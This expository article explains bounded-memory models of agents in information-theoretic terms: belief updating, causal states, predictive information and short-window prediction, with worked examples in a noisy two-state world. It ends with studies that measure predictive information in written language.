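# Bounded memory as a model of limited agents: learning as keeping the part of the past that predicts the future

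## An agent that carries its past in a memory

Bounded memory is one way to model an agent with limited resources. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as a thermostat, a chess program or an animal. If it runs for long enough, it will receive more observations than it can store and will have to act on a summary of them. Bounded-memory models give the agent a memory of fixed capacity and treat learning as keeping the part of the past that helps predict the future. They draw on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn which actions raise a reward or lower a penalty.

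### The agent and its world

The model divides everything into an agent and the rest of the world. The computer scientist Roy Fox set it out in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name royf. In the first post, *Reinforcement Learning a Nonstandard Introduction*, W is the state of the world and M is the state of the agent, which can be a mind, a machine or a monkey. W and M take turns changing, as in chess, where the board stays the same while the player thinks and the player's mind stays the same while the opponent moves.

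1. The agent receives an observation O_t, which depends on the hidden world state W_t with probability σ(O_t | W_t).
2. The agent replaces its old memory state M_{t−1} with a new one, M_t, by a rule q(M_t | M_{t−1}, O_t). This rule is the inference policy.
3. The agent picks an action A_t by a second rule, π(A_t | M_t), the control policy.
4. The world moves to a new state W_{t+1} with probability p(W_{t+1} | W_t, A_t).

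Such a process is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment fixes σ and p, while the designer or evolution determines q and π. The agent loses anything it saw earlier and did not carry forward in its memory state.

An agent's designer can build what they already know into the update rule, leaving the memory M_t for what they could not know in advance. In the discussion under *The Bayesian Agent*, royf (2012) gives the example of a Mars rover. Its engineers know the gravity on Mars before launch, so they can build it into the update rule. Nobody knows the wind speed at the landing site, so the rover has to measure it and keep the result in memory.

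A good memory also has no value by itself. *Reinforcement Preference and Utility*, another post in the series, defines the agent's success in terms of world states and actions, not memory states. By this definition, an agent that predicts the stock market perfectly but neither invests nor tells anyone has achieved nothing.

The smallest world in which all this can be worked out by hand has two states, A and B, and switches between them with probability 0.2 at each step. The agent sees the state either directly or through observations that are right with probability 0.8. The noisy version comes from *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs* (Fox and Tishby, 2012), where "passive" means that actions incur costs but do not change the world. In the paper's simulation, the memory also has two states. The memory state is also the agent's action, which is a guess at the current state of the world, and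 a wrong guess incurs a cost of one unit.

### Four measures of information

*Entropy*, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about a variable X, in bits. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. Before any observation, A and B are equally likely, so the entropy of the world state is 1 bit. For someone who knows the current state, the entropy of the next one is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

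*Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The current state gives I(W_t; W_{t+1}) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the next state. Mutual information is symmetric, so the next state gives the same amount of information about the current one.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a distribution P lies from another, Q, by the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes from P using a code designed for Q. If P is the forecast for the next state after seeing A (0.8, 0.2) and Q is the forecast without any observation (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.278 bits. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is the average divergence between what one expects after learning something and what one expected before. Divergence is not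 symmetric, and swapping P and Q here gives 0.322 bits.

The *data processing inequality* limits how much information any summary can hold. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). For example, a noisy observation is related to the next world state only through the current one, and it matches that next state with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The observation therefore provides 1 − 0.904 = 0.096 bits about the next state, well under the 0.278 bits that the current state provides. An agent computes its memory state from its observable history, the full sequence of observations so far, so no inference policy can put more information about the world into memory than the history contained.

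### Why the past matters to an agent that sees only part of the present

Given the full present state of a system, its past and future are independent. This is mostly a consequence of how "state" is defined. A ball's position in flight is not its full state, because its next position also depends on its velocity. The full state includes the velocity and whatever else is needed so that knowing the ball's past would not improve the forecast. In the two-state world with direct sight, an agent that sees A expects A next with probability 0.8, however long the world has been in A.

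Noisy observations break this independence. Suppose the latest observation is A. If the one before was also A, the probability that the world is now in A is 0.895. If it was B, the probability is only 0.653. The probability that the next state is A also differs, at 0.737 in the first case and 0.592 in the second. On average, the earlier observation adds 0.062 bits of information about the present state beyond what the latest one provides. The world is the same in both versions, and its future is still independent of its past given its present state, but here the agent can't see that state directly.

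Fox gives the example of a laptop owner who is on the way to a meeting and remembers copying the presentation to the laptop. For the owner's partner, who has no such memory, past and future are correlated, so a reliable report on whether the file was copied would greatly improve the partner's forecast of the meeting. If the partner had put the chance at one half, and files stay where people put them, the report would give the partner 1 bit of information. It would give an owner who is 99 per cent sure only about 0.08 bits on average, because the owner's memory already holds most of the information the past carries about the meeting.

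Then the partner switches on the laptop and they both see that the file is there. The file's history no longer matters to either of them, since who put it there makes no difference to the meeting. If a hacker deletes it on the way, its absence at the meeting won't be evidence that the owner forgot to copy it, because both of them saw it. So memory and inspection are substitutes. The owner's memory had already provided the information that looking at the hidden part of the world would have provided, and it is useful only to the extent that looking is impossible or takes time or effort.

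### Reactive and retentive agents

A reactive agent acts on the latest observation alone, as a doorbell rings when pressed, whatever happened a minute before. A retentive agent acts on a memory state that summarises its history. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best retentive one. Memory adds nothing when the agent sees the whole world state, and Fox points to programs that played Atari video games well using only the four most recent screen frames.

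In the noisy two-state world, the gap vanishes, at least for guessing. If an agent was certain of A one step ago, it now expects A with probability 0.8. If it then observes B, and observations are right with probability 0.8, the two pieces of evidence cancel and leave even odds. An agent that was less than certain should side with the observation. The best guess is therefore always the latest observation, and memory contributes its 0.062 bits or more without ever correcting a guess. Those bits would help only if the agent could act on its degree of confidence, for example by staking more money when it is surer. In a slower world, where the probability of keeping the state is 0.95 instead of 0.8, memory can change the best guess, because two observations of A outweigh a B that follows them.

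When the past matters, an agent could keep all of it, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two possible observations per step, there are 2^t possible histories after t steps, which is 1,024 after ten steps and more than a billion after the thirty steps of Fox and Tishby's simulation. Storing any one of these thirty-step histories takes only thirty bits, but a control policy has to assign an action to every history that might occur. *Point-Based Value Iteration*, a later post in the LessWrong series, calculates that with two actions to choose from after each history, there are 2^(2^n) possible policies for n further steps, or more than four billion for five steps. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* discusses this growth, which planning researchers call the "curse of history", alongside the better-known curse of dimensionality, which comes from the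 number of world states. A long-lived agent therefore has two reasons to compress its past, since a full history needs ever more storage and a policy covering every possible history is too large to write down.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly the modeller's choice. Fox shows that any retentive agent can be modelled as a reactive one in a larger environment, by treating its memory as a part of the environment that it can read and write perfectly and without penalty. Real agents similarly use their surroundings as memory, as with a string tied around a finger or footprints in snow. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines an artifact as a feature of the environment whose present appearance reliably encodes something about the past, and proves that artifacts reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. The length of an agent's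 history alone is therefore not enough to determine how much memory it needs, because the environment may store some of the information.

### Learning as choosing what to keep

The thesis is that a bounded agent has a memory with limited capacity, and that learning is choosing what to keep in it. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) similarly describes boundedness as a limit on what the agent can retain from its past, and learning as the attempt to retain what is relevant to predicting the future.

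The standard of relevance comes from an earlier paper, *Predictability, complexity and learning*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001). They define the predictive information of a process as the mutual information between its past and its future. They argue that because acting takes time, sense data can guide an action only if they carry information about the world at the later moment when the action takes effect. "Nonpredictive information is useless to the organism," they conclude, and they add that most of what an observer collects over a long period is nonpredictive.

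*Update Then Forget* (royf, 2013) gives the example of a poker player who learns perhaps 50 bits about the order of the deck during a round. After the next shuffle, only two or three of those bits remain useful, because they reveal something about an opponent's character, such as a tendency to bluff. The player still remembers the rest, but they no longer describe anything that will affect play.

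The argument shows that information has to be predictive to be useful, but not that all predictive information is useful. A player could learn to predict the flicker of the lamp over the table without winning any more money. royf also concedes an exception to the advice to update on evidence and then forget it. The advice holds for an agent that updates perfectly, but people update badly and benefit from keeping old evidence so that they can go back and find the mistake. A defender of the thesis that useful information must be predictive can answer that this evidence is still predictive for someone who has not yet drawn the right conclusion from it. That seems correct, but it makes the value of a memory depend on how well its owner reasons, and so on computation as well as storage.

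Fox and Tishby turned the principle into a design problem. An agent with unlimited memory would maintain its belief, the probability it should assign to each world state given everything it has observed. Fox and Tishby call this unrealistic for a bounded agent. They instead seek a memory state that loses some relevant information but keeps the cost of acting low, and that carries no more information than that level of cost requires. They set one limit on the information that passes from the old memory state to the new one, and another on the information that passes from the senses into memory.

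Other authors measure capacity differently, and the measures do not agree. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) count states in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*. Under one of their two definitions, a bounded agent has converged once the minimal number of states needed to describe its future behaviour can no longer fall. An engineer would more naturally count bits of storage, and an information theorist would measure the mutual information between the memory state and the history. A two-state memory that copies the latest observation takes up one bit of storage and shares one bit with the history. If the copying goes wrong one time in five, the memory still has two states and takes up one bit, but it shares only 0.278 bits with the history.

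## What an agent with unlimited memory would keep

An agent with unlimited memory could store its whole observable history. But much of that history may have no bearing on the present state of the world, so the agent could keep less without losing any information about that state. The least it could keep without such a loss is a standard for judging limited memories.

### The belief and how to update it

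A statistic is anything an agent can compute from its observable history, such as the latest observation or the number of times it has seen A. A *sufficient* statistic keeps all the history's information about the world state. The complete history is sufficient, so a sufficient statistic may not save any space. A *minimal* sufficient statistic can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, so it distinguishes two histories only if every sufficient statistic does.

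royf identifies this minimum with the belief, B_t(W_t) = Pr(W_t | O_1, …, O_t). *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) gives a short proof for a fixed unknown quantity, and the same reasoning works for a changing world state. The belief is sufficient because it already is the probability of each world state given the whole history, and going back to the history would not change it. To see that it is minimal, take any other sufficient summary T. Since T is sufficient, the probabilities of the world states given T are the same as those given the history. Those probabilities are the belief, so anyone who has T can work out the belief from it.

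The belief is also enough for acting well, because actions can affect only the future, and the future depends on the past only through the present world state. Fox shows that when the space of memory states is unlimited, the best inference policy is to have the memory state represent the belief. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports a related result by John Wentworth that if a regulator maximises expected utility and does not randomise needlessly, its action is a function of the belief alone.

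The agent needs only its last belief and the new observation to update its belief. It first averages the transition probabilities over the old belief, which gives the probability of each current state before it accounts for the new observation. It then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, σ(O_{t+1} | W_{t+1}), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

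In the noisy two-state world, the agent starts with even odds. When it sees A, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, which rescale to a belief of 0.8 in A. The world may then switch, which lowers the probability of A to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent sees A again, the products are 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544 and 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064, and the belief rises to 0.544/0.608, or about 0.895. A third sighting raises it to 0.918. No run of As can raise it past about 0.925, because at that point the possible switch lowers the belief by as much as the next sighting raises it.

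Old observations soon have little effect on the belief. Five As in a row give a belief in A of 0.925, while a B followed by four As gives 0.921. But the effect never disappears completely. In this world, the belief in A is always above 0.56 when the latest observation was A and below 0.44 when it was B. Anyone who knows the exact belief can therefore identify the latest observation, reverse the update to recover the previous belief, and repeat this back to the start. After ten steps, the 1,024 possible histories lead to 1,024 different beliefs.

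One reader of royf's post objected that the argument does not establish when the history can be compressed to a sensible size. The example supports this objection, because its minimal sufficient statistic makes as many distinctions as the history itself and only moves the oldest ones into later and later decimal places. Some worlds allow more compression. Fox notes that with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, every belief is a Gaussian distribution of fixed spread, so the agent only has to remember its mean. In general, though, if beliefs are rounded to a grid, the number of memory states needed grows exponentially with the number of world states. By Fox's formula, a grid with edges of length 0.1 needs about 14 cells for two world states and more than twenty billion for ten.

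### How much an observation teaches

An update raises the information in memory about the current world state by I(W_t; M_t) − I(W_t; M_{t−1}). Fox showed that this gain is at most the average amount by which the agent's *subjective* surprise at an observation exceeds the *objective* surprise. A Bayesian update gains exactly that much. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so entropy is average surprise. Subjective surprise uses the probability given the agent's memory, Pr(O_t | M_{t−1}). Objective surprise uses the probability for someone who already knows the true world state, Pr(O_t | W_t).

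The derivation is short. Write H(X | Y) for the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

1. The agent computes M_t from M_{t−1} and O_t, so the data processing inequality gives I(W_t; M_t) ≤ I(W_t; M_{t−1}, O_t).
2. Subtracting I(W_t; M_{t−1}) from both sides leaves the gain on the left. On the right it leaves what the observation adds to the old memory, which is H(O_t | M_{t−1}) − H(O_t | W_t, M_{t−1}).
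3. The observation depends only on the world state, so the last term is simply H(O_t | W_t). The right-hand side is now average subjective surprise minus average objective surprise.

Only the first step is an inequality. It becomes an equality when M_t is a sufficient statistic of the old memory and the new observation, as it is after a Bayesian update.

Fox's example has two coins that look alike. One is fair and the other lands heads with probability 0.7. Someone picks one at random and tosses it. The chance of heads is 0.6, so the surprise is 0.737 bits for heads and 1.322 for tails, or 0.971 on average. A person who knew which coin it was would expect 1 bit of surprise from the fair coin and 0.881 from the loaded one, or 0.941 on average. The difference, about 0.03 bits, is the average information the toss gives about which coin was picked. Heads, for instance, raises the probability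 that the coin is the loaded one only from 0.5 to 0.583. The rest of the 0.971 bits concerns only how this particular toss came out.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to what is worth observing. Television static is highly unpredictable, but a viewer who knows that it is static will be no more surprised than an expert and will learn nothing from it. The useful observations are those that would surprise the agent more than they would surprise someone who already knew what the agent is trying to learn. The expected difference in surprise is called expected information gain, and it predates Fox's theorem. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) traces it to a 1956 paper by Lindley. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses it to decide which example a learning program should ask about next.

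### Updating and then forgetting

Once a perfect agent has updated its belief, it can discard the observation, since the belief contains everything the observation revealed about the world. Some of what the belief contains will also go out of date. After the first sighting in the noisy two-state world, the agent's memory holds 0.278 bits about the current state. After the world takes a step, the same memory holds only 0.096 bits about the new state, and the other 0.182 bits are about the previous one. The second sighting brings an average of 0.966 bits of subjective surprise and 0.722 bits of objective surprise. It adds the difference, 0.244 bits, for a total of 0.340 bits about the current state.

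The loss in this example is I(W_t; M_t) − I(W_{t+1}; M_t). That formula works if the agent only observes the world, but fails if the agent changes it, as royf shows with a variation on his poker example. Suppose the player knows 50 bits about the order of the deck and, instead of shuffling honestly, stacks it and so knows 100 bits about the new order. The formula gives a loss of −50 bits, even though the old order is gone and all 50 bits about it are useless.

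royf's remedy is to count what the memory holds about the action too:

I(W_t, A_t; M_t) − I(W_{t+1}; M_t)

Before the stacking, the player's memory holds 50 bits about the deck and 100 about the planned arrangement. Afterwards it holds 100 bits about the deck, so the loss is 50, as it should be. After an honest shuffle, the memory keeps only the two or three bits about the opponent's character, and the loss is about 47. The data processing inequality ensures that this measure is never negative, because the memory is connected to the next world state only through the present state and the action.

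The memory stays the same while the world takes its step, but its contents no longer describe anything that still exists, so the next update can clear them out. royf adds that in a world with reversible dynamics, information about the old state would never lose its relevance in this way. The loss happens because different starting points can lead to the same result, as when a shuffle leaves no trace of the order before it.

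### An agent whose model may be wrong

Two readers of royf's post doubted that evidence is disposable. One asked how an agent that had thrown away its data could find out that it had reasoned badly from them. The other remarked that sense data are neither true nor false, and thought that an agent should ideally store a somewhat compressed version of all of them, though this is often impractical. royf replied to the first reader that people are an exception because they update poorly.

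An agent can also go wrong by applying Bayes' theorem flawlessly to the wrong model. A commenter on royf's earlier post about the belief described drawing three red jellybeans in a row from a bowl. If the bowl started with ten red and ten white, the chance that the next is red is 7/17. If a monkey filled the bowl by tossing in either colour with equal probability, the chance is still 1/2. If the proportion was completely unknown, it is 4/5. An agent that is certain about the monkey has no reason to remember the draws, because under that model they don't help predict the next one. If it discards them and later suspects that the proportion was unknown, it can't calculate the 4/5.

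royf's answer to worries of this kind is to make the belief bigger. Whatever the designer is unsure of can become part of the hidden world state, and "ultimately, we could include all of physics in our belief". Fox makes the same point in his thesis about unknown parameters of the dynamics. Take the two-state world with direct sight. An agent that knows the switching probability needs to remember only the current state. One that does not know it can add a count of the switches so far, along with the number of steps. Each count takes about ten bits after a thousand steps, where the full record takes a thousand. So doubt about the model does not by itself require raw data, provided that the truth is among the possibilities the agent started with. There is a price, as royf concedes: a larger space of beliefs makes learning harder.

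The reply fails when the true process is not on the agent's list of hypotheses. Suppose the world repeats the sequence 0011, and the agent models it as tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Under that model, the counts of 0s and 1s are sufficient, and their order is irrelevant. After a thousand symbols, the agent has counted 500 of each and believes it is watching a nearly fair coin. Its surprise averages about one bit per symbol, as it would for a fair coin, so keeping a running total of its surprise would not reveal the error either. If the agent had kept the last twenty symbols as well as the counts, it could have seen that the sequence is perfectly predictable.

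Statisticians face the same problem when they check a model against data. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) splits the probability of a data set into three factors. The posterior is used for inference, the distribution of the minimal sufficient statistic for checking the prior, and the distribution of the data given that statistic for checking the model. An agent that has kept only its belief can no longer check the model, and it cannot use the sufficient statistic as a substitute. According to *Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection* (2011), if one simulates new data from the fitted model, the statistic will agree with its observed value whether or not the model is valid. In the 0011 case, the simulated sequences would contain about 500 ones, as the real one does.

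*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends comparing simulated data with the actual data to find where a model fails, and warns that treating inference purely as updating can make people complacent about the models they already have. The commenters seem to be right on this point. royf's defence holds for the agent he describes, which updates exactly within a model that allows for the truth, but no real agent can be sure it meets those conditions, so keeping some raw data is a sensible precaution. The theory still applies to an agent that does this, because raw data also takes up memory and the agent must choose which data to keep. For the 0011 sequence, twenty consecutive symbols would be more useful than many more summary counts.

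### Causal states

An agent that holds beliefs needs a list of hidden world states to have beliefs about. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and others developed from the late 1980s, needs no such list and starts from the observations alone. It puts two histories into the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future of any length. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) uses "causal" only in the weakest sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another with some probability.

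The causal states are provably a minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the process. They are sufficient by definition, because every history in a causal state gives the same forecast. To see that they are minimal, suppose another way of grouping histories predicts equally well. If one of its groups contained histories from two causal states, the forecast for that group would be a mixture of two different forecasts. The mixture would be more uncertain than the two forecasts are on average, so the grouping would predict worse. Each group must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from histories of zero probability, which means the other grouping can only split causal states further. The current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state, so an agent can track causal states step by step, just as it tracks a belief.

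The entropy of the causal state is the *statistical complexity* of the process, written C_μ. It is the average amount of memory, in bits, that perfect prediction requires. The theorems assume that the process is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and that its probabilities are known exactly. The minimum also applies only to predicting the whole future. An agent interested in only the next few steps can save memory by merging histories that differ only in what they imply for the distant future.

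A process may need to store more information than it passes on. By the data processing inequality, the predictive information cannot exceed the statistical complexity, but it can be much smaller. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that the two are equal only if the future eventually reveals which causal state the process was in. Otherwise, the difference is the uncertainty about that state that remains even when the whole future is known.

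In the two-state world with direct sight, there are two causal states, one for histories that end in A and one for histories that end in B. They are equally common, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit, while the predictive information is only 0.278 bits. An agent needs the full bit because it should forecast A with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. Someone who sees only what comes next cannot be sure which state came before and is left with 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The memory required equals the predictive information plus the randomness per step, here 0.278 + 0.722 = 1. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Statistical Complexity of Simple 1D Spin Systems*, derive the same relation for a line of atomic magnets that each point up or down and interact only with their neighbours.

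The gap is widest when the world is almost random. If the probability of switching rises from 0.2 to 0.49, the past provides only about 0.0003 bits about the future, but the two forecasts still differ slightly, so perfect prediction still requires 1 bit of memory. At exactly 0.5 the forecasts are the same, the causal states merge into one, and the memory required drops to zero. Crutchfield and Feldman find the same jump in their magnets, where the two states merge only at infinite temperature.

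The repeating sequence 0011 has four causal states, one for each position in the cycle, and the last two symbols are enough to identify the position. In *Optimal Causal Inference*, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) calculate that the sequence stores 2 bits and conveys 2 bits from past to future. None of the stored information is wasted, because every continuation of the sequence reveals where in the cycle that continuation began. They also recover the causal states as the limiting case of a trade-off between prediction and storage, as the penalty on storage shrinks towards zero.

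The noisy two-state world is at the other extreme. Each belief gives different odds for the next observation, so there are as many causal states as beliefs, and an exact belief encodes the entire past. The memory needed for perfect prediction therefore grows without limit as the history grows. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain in *Divergent Predictive States* that this is usual for processes with finitely many hidden states, which generally require uncountably many beliefs for exact prediction and have infinite statistical complexity. Yet this world's past provides less than 0.278 bits of information about its future, because all of that information has to pass through the link between one world state and the next. Most of the unlimited storage barely improves prediction. The latest observation alone gives 0.034 bits about the next one, and the latest two together give 0.039.

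## How much of the past bears on the future

The whole past of the noisy two-state world provides only about 0.05 bits of information about its future observations, but the pasts of other processes can provide far more. Knowing how much predictive information a record contains, and how that amount changes with the record's length, helps in deciding what a limited memory should keep.

### Why most of a long record is irrelevant

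Take a process whose statistics do not change over time, and write S(T) for the entropy of T successive observations. A past of length T has entropy S(T), a future of length T′ has entropy S(T′), and the two together have entropy S(T+T′). Bialek and colleagues compute the predictive information as the difference between the separate entropies and the joint one:

I(past; future) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T+T′)

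Over long stretches, each new observation adds a roughly constant amount of new randomness, S₀. The entropy is therefore S₀T plus a remainder, S₁(T), that grows more slowly than T. The proportional parts cancel in the formula for predictive information, since S₀T + S₀T′ − S₀(T+T′) = 0. Randomness that is new at each step can't help predict the other steps. If the future goes on forever, the predictive information is exactly S₁(T).

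In the two-state world where the agent sees the state directly, the first observation brings 1 bit and each later one brings 0.722 bits, so T observations bring S(T) = 0.722T + 0.278 bits. Only 0.278 of those bits concern the future, however long the agent watches. After 1,000 steps the agent has taken in about 722 bits, so the part that concerns the future is only about 1/2,600 of the total.

In any such process where each step adds some randomness, the predictive share of the record tends to zero, because S₁ grows more slowly than T. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns. It does not apply to the repeating sequence 0011, whose steps add no randomness. The formula counts every statistical dependence, even any too hard to compute in practice, as in a pseudorandom sequence.

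### A coin of unknown bias

If an agent knows a coin's bias, earlier tosses don't help it predict later ones. If it instead starts out treating every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it learns something about the bias from each toss, which helps it predict all later tosses.

The entropy of 1,000 tosses is 725.7 bits. All 1,001 possible counts of heads are equally likely, so the count contributes log₂ 1,001 = 9.97 bits. For any given count, all orders of heads and tails are equally likely, and the order contributes another 715.8 bits on average. To someone who knew the bias, the tosses would still have an average of 0.7213 bits of entropy each, or 721.3 bits in all. The remaining 4.4 bits are the information the tosses give about the bias, and therefore all the information they give about future tosses.

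| Tosses | Entropy of the record (bits) | Entropy of the exact count (bits) | Information about future tosses (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 725.7 | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 721,357 | 19.9 | 9.4 |

An agent can forget the order of the tosses without losing any predictive information, which reduces what it must store from 726 bits to about 10. The count still takes more than twice the 4.4 bits of predictive information because it also reflects chance variation. A fair coin typically lands about 16 heads above or below 500, so the last digit of the count reveals very little about the bias. But each extra head slightly changes the best forecast, which is a 0.500 chance of heads after 500 heads and 0.501 after 501, so an agent needs the exact count to make exact forecasts.

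The same calculation applies to the two-state world if the agent doesn't know the switching probability and starts with a uniform prior over it. Each step is then a coin toss that decides whether the world switches. After 1,000 steps, the past provides about 4.7 bits of information about the future. About 4.4 of those bits concern the switching probability, and the rest come from knowing the current state.

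### Three ways for predictive information to grow

Bialek and colleagues distinguish three kinds of growth in predictive information. It stays *constant* when there is nothing to learn beyond the current situation, as in the two-state world with known probabilities or a periodic sequence once the agent has found its place in the cycle.

The information that past observations carry about the future grows logarithmically with their number when the agent has to learn a fixed number of unknown parameters. With K parameters and N observations, the leading term is (K/2) log₂ N bits. The error in estimating a parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the parameter values that still fit the data occupy a fraction of the original range proportional to N^(−K/2). Narrowing the possibilities to that fraction takes (K/2) log₂ N bits, apart from a constant. For a coin with unknown bias, K is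 1, so four times as many tosses halve the error and add one bit.

Counting parameters can mislead, though. Bialek and colleagues give the example of a probability curve shaped by sin(αx), with α as the only unknown. A large enough α makes the curve wiggle so fast that it can fit almost any small set of data points. If the prior allows very large values, the logarithmic growth may set in only after more observations than anyone will ever make.

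Predictive information grows as a *power law* when the agent keeps finding more to learn. Suppose it has to learn the shape of a smooth probability curve without knowing a formula for it. With more samples, it can divide the range into finer bins and estimate the curve's height in each. In the case Bialek and colleagues worked out, the number of useful bins and the predictive information both grow as √N. After a million observations, √N is 1,000, while ½ log₂ N is only about 10. The power must stay below 1, because an agent that added bins as fast as it collected samples would never have enough samples in any bin to learn from.

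They also tested the classification on three simulated chains of a billion spins, which are atomic magnets that point up or down. They read each chain as a string of binary digits, counted how often every "word" of N digits occurred, and computed the entropy for each word length. In the first chain, only neighbours interacted, always with the same strength. In the second, the program drew a new random strength for these interactions every 400,000 spins. The third also had interactions between distant spins, which were weaker on average with distance, and the program redrew all the strengths at the same interval.

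The total entropy rose almost in a straight line for all three chains, so it did not distinguish them. When Bialek and colleagues subtracted the straight line, the remainder stayed constant for the fixed interaction, grew logarithmically with word length for the changing interaction between neighbours, and grew as a power law for the long-range interactions. The fixed chain is equivalent to the earlier two-state world, with neighbours agreeing 88 per cent of the time, so its remainder should be about 0.47 bits. When the interaction strength changes, a longer word gives a better estimate of one unknown number. With long-range interactions, a longer word also makes it possible to estimate ever weaker interactions.

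The kind of growth determines whether a fixed memory can ever be enough for a bounded agent. A 4-bit memory cannot hold everything that 1,000 tosses reveal about a coin, however cleverly the agent uses it. If predictive information grows without limit, every fixed memory eventually becomes too small, though under logarithmic growth this can take a very long time.

### How well a short window predicts

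Good prediction may need only a short stretch of recent observations. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that if a process has I bits of predictive information, an agent that sees only the latest ℓ observations can forecast the next one with an average error of at most I/ℓ bits. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best forecast from the entire past and the best forecast from the window. A window of I/ε observations keeps the average error to at most ε.

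If a forecast is bad because something before the window affects the next observation, that observation will reveal some of the missing information and then become part of the window. Since the past holds only I bits of information about the future, large errors can't continue for long. The proof makes this precise in four steps.

1. The window's expected error at time t is the information that the observation x_t provides about everything older than the window, beyond what the window already provides.
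2. Take any block of ℓ successive observations. The information they provide about the past before the block is at most I, and it is the sum of what each observation adds to the earlier ones in the block.
3. At each step inside the block, the window reaches back at least to the start of the block. The error at that step is therefore no larger than the corresponding term in the sum.
4. The ℓ errors in the block add up to at most I, so their average is at most I/ℓ.

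In the noisy two-state world, where an exact belief takes unlimited storage, I is about 0.05 bits, so the theorem guarantees an average error of at most about 0.01 bits for a window of five observations. A forecast from the latest observation alone comes within 0.007 bits of the best possible forecast, and one from the latest two comes within about 0.001.

The theorem holds even when the distant past never stops affecting the future. A process with n hidden states has at most log₂ n bits of predictive information, so a window of log₂ n/ε observations is enough, however slowly the effect of its starting state fades. Sharan and colleagues also show that some processes with n hidden states need a window of this order, so the bound can't be improved much in general.

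However, Sharan and colleagues cite examples in which perfect prediction requires a summary of the past exponentially longer than I. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the right forecast for every possible window. Unless its designer built these forecasts in, the agent has to learn and store them. With 26 letters and a window of 20, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible windows. Sharan and colleagues prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can in general avoid needing exponentially large amounts of data.

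Averaging over time also hides rare but important errors. For example, a process might run in blocks of 1,000 binary symbols, where the first symbol is random, the next 998 are tosses of a fair coin, and the last repeats the first. An agent with a clock and a ten-symbol window makes an error of 1 bit on the last symbol and no error on the others, for an average of 0.001 bits per symbol. If the first symbol showed which of two doors was safe, the agent would have to guess when choosing a door at the end of the block.

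Sharan and colleagues accept this point and see their theorem partly as a criticism of average error. They note that the main message of a story is not in any short stretch of it, and suggest testing predictors at selected moments, the way a question about a story tests its reader. For financial forecasting, they think average error is a sensible measure and the theorem is good news.

The bound I/ℓ is useless if I is infinite, as it is for the coin. But the proof involves only the next ℓ observations, so S₁(ℓ) can replace I. The guaranteed error is then S₁(ℓ)/ℓ, which still tends to zero, though slowly under a power law. If predictive information grows as the 0.6th power of length, halving the guaranteed error takes a window 5.7 times as long, rather than twice as long as when I is finite.

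### Predictive information in written language

Written language seems to show roughly this kind of growth. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text and found that their uncertainty kept falling until they had seen about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the data in 1990 and proposed that the entropy of a text grows as the square root of its length. Later researchers relaxed this to a claim about predictive information alone, which allows for a constant amount of new randomness per letter. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes such power-law growth as a plausible candidate for a statistical universal of language and connects it with Heaps' law, which describes how vocabulary grows with text length. This fits Bialek and colleagues' explanation, since longer texts give the reader more words and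 names to learn.

Measuring the growth directly is hard because almost every long passage occurs only once, so researchers can't estimate its probability by counting. Recent studies instead use large language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers compute the probability a model gives a passage with and without the text before it. The increase in the passage's log probability (base 2) when the earlier text is included estimates, in bits, the information the two share.

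Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, made this measurement with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on books published before 1919 and on Wikipedia. They found that the predictive information grew as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurement to about 100 kilobytes of text on each side, using four models and 500 documents of each type. The exponents were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, so doubling the length raises the predictive information by about half. The growth showed no sign of levelling off.

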